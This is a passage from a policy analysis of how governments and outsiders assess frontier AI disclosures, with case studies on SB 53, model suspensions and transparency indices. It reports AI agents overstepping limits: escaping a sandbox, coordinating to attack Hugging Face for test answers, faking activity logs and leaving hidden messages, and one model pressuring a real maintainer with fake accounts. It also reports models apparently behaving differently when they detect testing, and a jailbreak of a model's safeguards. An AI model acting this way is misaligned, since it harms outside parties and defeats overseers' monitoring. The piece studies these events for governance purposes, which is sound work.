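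Officials concluded that the model was a security risk and that its guardrails were weaker than Anthropic had suggested. They spent about 24 hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model voluntarily. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were among those who spoke to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in calls that Cai and Haslett describe as tense.

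On June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department suspending access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic took the models offline for all customers to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

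The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known software flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (Davison, 2026) reproduced more of the statement, in which the company complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company argued that if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall, no developer could release a new model. It also repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law.

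Two days later, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to lift the order. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic*). They thought it was dangerous to take away the best defensive tools without good reason while China's models were only months behind. They also asked for an "open, scientific and transparent process" in future.

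The government restored access in stages, first letting Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American firms in late June (Reuters, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). It lifted the controls on June 30, and both models returned the next day. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that Fable 5 now had an improved classifier, which Anthropic said blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic said CAISI tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong".

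### Prudence or misjudgment?

The case for prudence is that officials could not know on June 12 how well the model's safeguards would hold. A company had assured them that the safeguards were strong, but within two days of release a credible source had found a way past them. If more bypasses followed, the public would soon have a model close to one that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general use. Officials could reverse a pause, but the harm from a serious attack might have been permanent. They had also asked before issuing an order. In one case in Amazon's report, the model supplied an exploit (a working way to use a flaw), so the problem was a little worse than Anthropic's first description suggested. The models later returned with better safeguards.

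The case for misjudgment is that officials answered the wrong question. They had evidence that someone could bypass the safeguards, but every developer's safeguards have that weakness to some degree. They should have asked whether the bypass gave an attacker anything that other available models did not. Anthropic had checked and said it did not, and the experts' letter broadly supports the company. Government testers could have run the same comparison on a rival's model, probably in a day or two. The remedy was also an odd fit, because a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one.

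Misjudgment seems the better explanation for shutting the models down for weeks, though a pause of a few days to run that comparison would have been easy to defend. But most of the technical account comes from Anthropic, which had a great deal to lose, and some of the experts worked for companies that use its models. The government has not published its reasoning, which might look better if it did.

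Government ignorance is not a full explanation either. Anthropic said that the US government and AISI had both helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, that the testing took thousands of hours, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Somebody in the government therefore understood these safeguards quite well. If the officials who met on June 12 did not consult those testers, the fault was in how the government was organized.

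They also had no procedure to follow. The president's order of June 2 provided only for voluntary testing, so no rule set how serious a bypass had to be before the government stepped in. In *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Hendrix (2026) treated the directive as further evidence that the country needs a more stable regulatory system. The episode is awkward for both critics and supporters of disclosure because it shows that officials can overreact to a report they have not put in context, and that they will act on alarming information whether or not a law gives them a sensible way to do it.

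### How the UK institute investigated its own incident

AISI had its own incident a few weeks later. In a July 2026 test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It published an analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in October.

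One innocent explanation was that the model had mistaken the target for part of the exercise. To test this, the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall. When the researchers separately asked the model about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. So neither a mistake about the target nor an inability to recognize the harm seems to explain the behavior.

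A regulator who had only read a report of the incident could not have learned this. The company would have described what happened and perhaps offered the innocent explanation, which the regulator could only have accepted or rejected. The institute could change one fact, run the model again and count the results. Publishing the analysis also let other people look for faults in it. Anthropic did not dispute that the conduct was serious, and called it "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own published assessment.

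Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Despite its skill, the institute could not tell whether the models had become better behaved or just better at recognizing a test. The incident also shows that experts make mistakes, since a more cautious setup would have kept the model away from real people's software.

### Confirming the weaknesses in cryptography

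Governments had much less trouble understanding the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported to the US government before announcing them on December 5, 2026. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, after a briefing from the US, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. Like the companies, the centre saw no immediate threat.

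This is the clearest case of officials understanding what a developer told them, and the conditions were unusually good. The NSA and GCHQ, the British intelligence agency to which the cyber center belongs, have for generations employed mathematicians to study codes. GCHQ's staff invented a form of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, several years before academics published the idea. An expert can also check a mathematical weakness for herself, because the attack either works as described or does not. And officials already knew what to do about the weakness, since the US had published replacement standards in 2024.

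A government assessing a claim that a model is safe enough to release has none of these advantages. No agency has studied the question for generations, nobody can prove the answer, and there is no agreed remedy. The cryptography case therefore shows more about what a government can do once it has built up expertise than about what a new AI office could do next year.

### Which information needs an expert

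The critics' argument is weakest for facts about what a company did. An official doesn't need training in machine learning to understand that a developer has a model it has not announced, that it skipped a promised test, that somebody stole the model's weights, or that people now review much less of an AI system's work than they used to. She can check dates and call the outside evaluator, and the SEC could have caught Madoff with this kind of information.

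Test scores fall in between. A generalist can use them if they arrive in a standard format with the right comparisons. An expert has to choose those comparisons only once. Without them, the generalist may dismiss a dangerous result or treat an ordinary weakness as an emergency, as the officials did in June.

Other judgments always need specialists, including whether a test could have found the danger, whether a safeguard would withstand a determined attacker, and whether a model behaved well because it had detected that it was being tested. A regulator will also need specialists to help decide how much risk is acceptable, but they should not make that decision alone because it is partly a political choice. Even the developers' own experts are unsure about some of these questions, so a government that doesn't ask for information until it fully understands frontier models will go without that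 information for a long time.

The Stanford researchers who questioned whether institutions could carry out disclosure rules were right that an agency needs expertise to make such a rule useful. But it needs most of that expertise to design the questions and judge the hardest answers, so not everyone who reads a filing has to be an expert.

### How governments have become more capable

Hiring has made the clearest difference. In 2025 AISI advertised technical posts at salaries of up to about £145,000, which is high for the British civil service but far below what frontier companies pay senior researchers. It still recruited more than 100 technical staff, probably in part because AISI's researchers can study models from several rival companies, which employees of any one company cannot do. The R Street Institute's prediction that officials would always be a "B-team" has not held up well in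 Britain, although a state agency in California or New York would find it harder to offer researchers the same access.

The cost is modest if developers share it. Twenty specialists at $400,000 each, including overheads, would cost $8 million a year. Split among six companies, that is about $1.3 million each, or less than 0.3% of revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. New York already charges developers for part of the cost of its regime.

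Secondments are quicker than hiring. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, American federal agencies can borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and state governments, usually for up to two years, but not from ordinary companies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre does borrow company employees. Under its Industry 100 scheme, they work part-time at the center while their employers keep paying them. The center gains current knowledge but loses it when the secondments end.

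Standard formats help officials who will never be specialists. Poireault reported that after the June order, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, including an agreed definition of a universal jailbreak. With such a scale, the officials who met on June 12 could have asked where Amazon's finding ranked. Because the companies are writing the scale, a government should have its own testers check that the scale does not understate serious problems.

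Direct testing may teach officials the most. AISI could put Mythos Preview's score in context because it had run earlier models on the same simulated network, and each new test adds to that record. An auditor can give a government conclusions, but an agency that does some of its own testing is better able to notice when an auditor has done a poor job.

### The risk of relying on people from industry

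Most people who can interpret a frontier model's test results learned to do so at the companies that build the models. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. People also move in the other direction. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the original California report and co-wrote the Carnegie report, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report, is at OpenAI.

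None of this shows that any of them favored a company. But officials who hope for a job in industry may go easy on a future employer, and those who have worked there may share its assumptions about which risks are realistic. Research on other regulators is mixed. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that SEC lawyers who went on to private law firms had on the whole been tougher in their cases, perhaps because toughness showed employers their skill.

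The patent study seems the closer parallel, because an AI evaluator who wants to work on frontier models has only a handful of possible employers, and they are the companies she evaluates. An SEC lawyer can move to any of dozens of firms that value a reputation for toughness. A government can reduce these conflicts of interest by making staff sell their shares, keeping them away from a former employer's models for a year or two, and requiring a wait before they join a company they have tested. Strict versions of these rules would also put off some of the best candidates.

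AISI's July incident is mildly reassuring because an institute full of people from industry published findings that embarrassed a leading developer. But the institute depends on developers' goodwill for access to their unreleased models, which gives even a scrupulous evaluator a reason to soften criticism. A legal right to test the models would remove that reason, whoever the government hired.

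## Does required disclosure change what companies do?

A disclosure law can work even when the officials who receive the reports do not understand them, as long as somebody else does and the company cares how that person reacts. Researchers have looked for this effect in other industries, where they can measure injuries, illnesses or pollution before and after a law takes effect. The best evidence that compulsory disclosure makes people safer comes from mining. The evidence for restaurant hygiene grades, the most famous success, looks much weaker than it once did. California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. It has changed what some developers publish, but nobody has shown that it has changed how safely they work.

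### Toxic chemicals

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Manufacturing plants that use more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report how much of it they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. Like SB 53, the inventory requires companies to report but does not limit what they do.

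Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by roughly 45% over about a decade. Investors seem to have been part of the reason, and they didn't need to understand toxicology to dislike an unexpected liability. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out in June 1989. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

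It is harder to show that disclosure caused the overall fall. Similar plants across the country had to start reporting at the same time, which left no good comparison group. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and some companies would have reduced waste anyway to save money.

Emissions may also have fallen less than reported, because plants may estimate their releases instead of measuring them. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from EPA air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always appear in the monitor readings. The paper also checked the first digits of the reported numbers against Benford's law, which holds that in many naturally occurring sets of figures, about 30% start with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. The numbers reported for lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern,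 which suggests that some plants reported inaccurately.

Reporting thresholds can also make a decline look larger than it is. A plant that reduces its use of a chemical to just below the threshold no longer has to report it, so its remaining emissions are left out of the totals. *What Do We Really Know?* (Bennear, 2008) estimated that this could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. SB 53 has a similar weakness, since developers don't have to publish a transparency report on a model trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations, however capable it is.

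### Restaurant grades

Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades are a standard example of disclosure that works. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared the county with the rest of California between 1995 and 1999. After grading began in 1998, inspection scores rose, customers paid more attention to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. The study became influential because the drop in admissions suggested that the grades had prevented serious illness.

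Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined that result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, using more hospital data and separate data on illnesses that doctors or laboratories must legally report. The effect on illness did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before Los Angeles introduced its grades, so illness there was likely to fall afterward anyway. When the researchers applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit.

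The new study mainly undermines the evidence on illness, so restaurants may still have become cleaner. But inspection scores can't safely replace that evidence, because an inspector may hesitate to take away an A once grades are posted in the window and a lower one could drive away customers.

### Mine safety

Evidence from mining is particularly relevant to AI because the disclosure requirement told the regulator nothing new. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration was already publishing mines' safety records online when Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010. The act required mine owners that file reports with the SEC to include those records in their financial reports as well.

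*The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to include safety records in their financial reports with mines whose owners did not. At the mines subject to the requirement, citations for safety violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the others. Labor productivity fell by about 0.9%.

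Improving safety slightly reduced productivity, which makes the result more believable. If head offices had merely improved their paperwork, miners would probably have produced as much per hour as before. Disclosure in financial reports probably changed what companies did because investors read those reports but seldom visit a mine regulator's website, and executives knew it.

Comparing listed companies' mines with privately owned ones can't entirely separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of a recent disaster. Three months before the act passed, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. The mine belonged to Massey Energy, a listed company, so managers and inspectors may have paid extra attention to other listed companies' mines afterward.

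### When disclosure is the wrong tool

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2014), two law professors, argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that mandated disclosure fails so regularly that lawmakers should mostly stop relying on it. Disclosure requires people to master unfamiliar subjects to make decisions they would often rather leave to someone else. Each notice may look reasonable, but people receive far more notices than they could read. Simplifying the forms helps less than reformers hope, because the choices remain complicated. Lawmakers keep passing disclosure rules because the rules cost the government little and offend few people.

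They mainly criticize disclosure to ordinary people, such as patients signing consent forms and borrowers taking out mortgages. A specialist who studies AI companies for a living is a very different reader, but she can also be given too much to read. If six developers each published four system cards a year as long as the 240-page one for Mythos Preview, she would have 5,760 pages to read each year before checking any of their claims.

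Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, are more optimistic but attach several conditions. People must receive the information in a form and at a time that fits how they already make decisions, and the company must notice when they choose differently. Some problems also suit disclosure better than others. Applied to mines and to frontier AI, four of the book's tests give quite different answers:

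| Condition for success | Mine safety | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what to measure | Mostly: injuries and citations | No agreed measure of catastrophic risk |
| Readers are able to act | Investors can sell; workers may be able to leave | Customers can switch, but people at risk from an attack or pandemic usually cannot protect themselves by switching |
| Companies know how to reduce the risk | Mostly | Only partly, especially for loss of control |
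| Uneven improvement is acceptable | To some extent, since each safer mine protects its own workers | Hardly, since one careless developer could cause a catastrophe |

The last condition is probably the most serious problem for AI. Disclosure lets each company decide how to respond, so some will respond more than others. If five developers became much safer and the sixth ignored its critics, the public could still face most of the original danger. If someone knew how to write a minimum standard, it would address this problem better than disclosure.

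### Who could respond if regulators don't

Outside readers, including experts at universities, advocacy groups and news organizations, can put pressure on frontier developers. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, uses a public dashboard to track changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them, as it explains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. But groups like this can read only what companies or governments publish, which excludes the confidential summaries of internal risk that go to California.

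Investors are a less reliable check on AI developers than they were on polluters. Bad news about AI could affect the share prices of Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, but both companies make most of their money from other products. More importantly, a factory's emissions are waste, whereas a model that is alarmingly good at finding software flaws may also be a better product, so an investor could read a frightening test result as a sign of future sales.

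Rivals have the skill to understand one another's reports and may take warnings seriously. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson studied press releases in which the US workplace safety regulator named companies with serious violations. Other nearby workplaces in the same industry then broke fewer rules. A single press release improved compliance about as much as 210 inspections would have. There are so few AI developers that they would hear of a penalty against a competitor at once. However, a company that learned of a competitor's new ability might hurry to match it, a risk that pollution disclosures don't create.

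Employees can compare a company's published framework with what happens at work. For example, the person assigned to run a promised test knows whether it was run, even if outsiders can't see this. The threat of a leak might therefore make a company more careful, even if nobody leaks anything. This check is weaker in California because late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the law's whistleblower protections, as Winshell reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

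Courts can order a company to produce documents and can hear experts for both sides, so a judge doesn't need to know about AI beforehand. Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they concealed serious risks of ChatGPT from the public, according to Action News Jax. A company's public statements help in this kind of case because the plaintiff can compare them with the company's internal records. But lawsuits usually come after the harm and can take years, so they are a poor safeguard against a catastrophe.

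### Why there is little to count

Researchers could study mine safety because there are thousands of mines and injuries are common. They will not be able to study catastrophic AI risk in the same way. Suppose, using invented figures, that six developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, and that a disclosure law would halve it. The chance of ten years with no catastrophe would be about 30% without the law (0.98^60) and about 55% with it (0.99^60). A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be unsurprising either way and would be weak evidence of whether the law had worked, even though the law would have prevented a great deal of expected harm.

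Researchers could instead count smaller failures, such as agents that escape a test environment, which would give them more data. But a company with good monitoring will discover more escapes than a careless one, so a rising count may mean that safety is getting worse or that detection is getting better. Researchers would at least need to know how many agents the company ran and how long each escape went unnoticed. They would also have to assume that whatever prevents small escapes prevents large ones, which may not be true of models that behave well when they think someone is watching.

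### The frameworks developers published

Brookings, a think tank, estimates that five to eight companies currently fall under SB 53, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also describes the law's computing threshold as several orders of magnitude above current training runs. But OpenAI and Anthropic both treat the law as applying to them, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold that high. Developers seldom publish how much computing power they use, so outsiders have to guess which companies the law covers.

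Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53. On December 19, 2025, it released a Frontier Compliance Framework covering cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, loss of control, and its response to safety incidents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic had endorsed the law, partly because it gave developers flexibility in implementing their safety measures. The new framework is separate from the company's older voluntary policy. SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks, but the state probably cannot use that rule to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy.

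OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, which predates SB 53. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had also published frameworks before 2026, so their existence is not evidence that the law changed much.

Publishing a framework also does not show that a company follows it. *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), from Stanford Law School, scored the act, SB 53, against ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague alignment. It concluded that the law produces "disclosure of intent", while catastrophic risk requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. In August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that handles AI bills, said it was still unclear whether anyone was complying.

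### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first well-known test of a framework came when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks but was taking precautions, including automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced abilities.

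Within five days, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The group argued that a "high" rating should also have triggered misalignment safeguards, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied and that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" the ability to work autonomously over long periods. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the new model's safety report, Fortune reported.

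The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not definitively show that the model lacked the necessary autonomy, since a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also thought that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before releasing a model that the rule might cover. According to Fortune, Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the apparent breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies.

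The state does not appear to have acted publicly on the allegation, so nobody has settled who was right. The episode shows both the use and the limits of a published framework. A small watchdog group outside government read two public documents, noticed an apparent contradiction and made the company respond within days. But the company had written the rule, explained what it meant when releasing the model, and judged for itself whether the model was autonomous enough to trigger the safeguards. The watchdog could complain about that interpretation but had no power to reject it, as a court could.

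### The attack that did not count as an incident

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the AI hosting platform, in July 2026. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives OpenAI's account of the attack. The company was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from doing so. It kept them in a closed environment with one internal service for fetching software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to their test.

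About 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Yet Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, and the models had escaped during an evaluation.

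The second reason is debatable. SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior. OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking, not deception. According to Mission Local, an investigation by the evaluator METR found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. But the law also requires the deception to show materially increased catastrophic risk, and the office could reasonably have doubted that it did.

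The number of incidents developers have reported under SB 53 is not public. The filings are confidential, and the office's first annual summary is not due until January 1, 2027. Some known incidents apparently fell outside the law, including cases in which Anthropic's and Meta's agents gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. A low official count would therefore be weak evidence that little had gone wrong.

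Even a broader law might not have produced a prompt report of the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. A company can't report an escape it hasn't noticed, so companies need better monitoring before they can improve their reporting.

### Enforcement through other laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29, as his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on November 16. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state wants a court to impose civil penalties and make OpenAI change its business practices.

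Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and nuisance laws. Those laws let him challenge the testing itself, whereas SB 53 penalizes failures to disclose, false statements and breaches of a company's own framework. No SB 53 case appears to have become public in the law's first eleven months.

The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. OpenAI may dispute all of this in court. If the state proves its allegations, the company's public assurances will serve as evidence against it, as some supporters of disclosure expect written records to do.

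According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number came from an investigation backed by subpoenas and, as far as the public record shows, not from a filing under SB 53. Even so, investigators have apparently learned little about the individual cases. The state says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The count is also hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran, how serious each case was, or how other developers compare.

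### Documents and conduct

The clearest changes from SB 53 are in documents. Anthropic wrote a new framework, and the state can now enforce the frameworks that other large developers had already published. Clear evidence of safer conduct is much harder to find. OpenAI put extra safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, but its framework already called for precautions at that level of risk, and the company might have taken them without the law.

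The attack on Hugging Face seems to have changed companies' behavior more than any filing did. After OpenAI disclosed it, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all publicized further incidents. OpenAI also let outside investigators in, but on restrictive terms. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had detected irregularities in May, and that they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the problem. These disclosures followed a public scandal, and SB 53 apparently required none of them.

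In August, OpenAI called for SB 53 to go further, a year after lobbying against the bill. An expert quoted by Fortune suggested that stricter rules might also help the company by hindering competitors. The change in OpenAI's political position does not necessarily mean that it tests its models more safely.

The information had a more visible effect on the state. Governor Newsom's September order, *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), cited revelations about agents defeating security protocols and apparent attempts to build biological weapons with AI. In November his office announced next steps toward compulsory safety standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and the first year did produce some. But much of that evidence came from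 Hugging Face, journalists, outside investigators and companies' own announcements, and one of its main lessons was that the law defined incidents too narrowly.

To find out whether developers are becoming safer, California would have to collect figures it could compare from year to year. It could ask how many agents each company tests, how many escape, how long the company takes to notice, and who notices first. Derek Johnson reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) that evaluators such as METR have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. If companies discovered escapes sooner, that would be decent evidence that this monitoring was improving, provided someone outside the company checked the dates.

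## Do companies keep voluntary promises to disclose?

SB 53 required few incident reports in its first year, so companies volunteered much of what the public learned about incidents. Their longer record is mixed. Developers have readily published what was easy to disclose or flattering, have been slower to share bad news, and have rewritten several promises that became hard to keep.

### What the Transparency Index measures

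The longest-running measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in October 2023. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other products can build on.) A company earns a point for each yes on 100 yes-or-no questions about what it has disclosed, such as how much computing power it used to train its main model, whether it tested the model's risks before release, and whether it has a policy to protect whistleblowers. Two researchers score every answer separately and settle any disagreement, and the company can then contest the result.

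A company earns points for describing its practices, whatever their quality, so a developer with poor safeguards could score highly by explaining them in detail.

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | BigCode (a Hugging Face and ServiceNow project), 85 | Adept, 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

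The researchers do not appear to have published a 2026 edition.

Scores rose in 2024 after the researchers began asking companies to submit their own reports. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), 14 of the 19 companies they contacted did so, and many published facts they had kept private. Outside attention can therefore lead companies to disclose information without a law. But the effect did not last, and in 2025 only seven of the 23 companies the researchers contacted sent reports.

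### How much did openness fall in 2025?

The drop of about 17 points in 2025 is hard to interpret because the questions changed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has 55 new questions, 36 altered ones and only 9 that stayed the same. Some questions also became stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for saying that its model could generate text, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

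The set of companies also changed. The nine that appear in both editions fell by only about 6 points on average, from 55 to 49. The four newcomers, xAI, Midjourney and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, averaged about 22, which lowered the overall average.

Even so, the largest AI companies did become less open. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, while IBM rose by 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose by 16. The index scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Their average fell by about 11 points, to 38. Stricter questions probably explain part of the drop, but not all of it. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but declined to in 2025, and Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model.

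Some companies explained why they withheld information. Anthropic described the answers to 27 of the 100 questions as proprietary. Google argued that figures on computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors and attackers reconstruct its methods. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can answer nearly every question, but IBM probably has fewer secrets worth protecting. It put the total cost of one of its Granite 3 models at $10 million, a small fraction of what a frontier model costs.

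The index covers many subjects that have little to do with catastrophic risk, such as water use and licensing. On the questions closest to that risk, companies were much more willing to publish results that help sell their models. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested their models' risks before release and published the results when the models came out.

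Companies disclose even less about AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports on a separate index of 30 agents. Developers published no internal safety results for 25 of them and no third-party test data for 23. Reports also go out of date when a company updates a model without revising its documents, a problem that ARI's *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency* calls "documentation drift".

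### The 2023 promises to the White House

Seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, and nine more had joined by July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, share information about risks with governments and one another, protect model weights, and publish reports on significant new models.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed a year after the first group. All 16 reported on their models' capabilities. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through testing agreements with the US AI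 Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. Eleven companies offered no public evidence that they had kept their promise to protect model weights.

A company could score low without breaking a promise because, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence. Some may have protected their weights without describing how. Scores can also overstate what a company did. Many companies earned full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images because they made no models that produced either. The scores also cannot show that signing changed anyone's behavior, since the companies that signed first may already have been more careful than the others.

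The voluntary commitments were loosely worded. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* notes that the commitments arguably did not require a report on the day of release. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and the original commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available. Both companies may have technically kept their promises, but for several weeks nobody outside Google could tell whether it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for dangerous abilities.

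### The 2024 promises in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more signed later. This promise was easier to check because it specified a document and a deadline.

About 12 of the 20 had published something by the end of that month. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon released theirs shortly before the Paris summit. xAI published a draft and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. Mistral and Samsung were among those that apparently missed the deadline.

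Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the 12 published frameworks with risk management practices from other dangerous industries and scored them between 8% and 35%. The deadline seems to have persuaded companies to write frameworks, but it did little to improve their quality.

Laws now require the largest developers to do the main things they promised in both rounds. California's SB 53 requires a safety framework and a transparency report by the day of release, so a large developer that delayed its report on a new frontier model, as Google did, would now risk a penalty. The EU AI Act requires testing and incident reports. Voluntary arrangements still cover some of what the law does not, including pre-release testing under the president's June order and the audits promised in September's Joint Commitment.

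### Anthropic's change of policy

In its original safety policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic made promises about disclosure and also promised to pause training more capable models if its safeguards failed to keep up with the models' dangers. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

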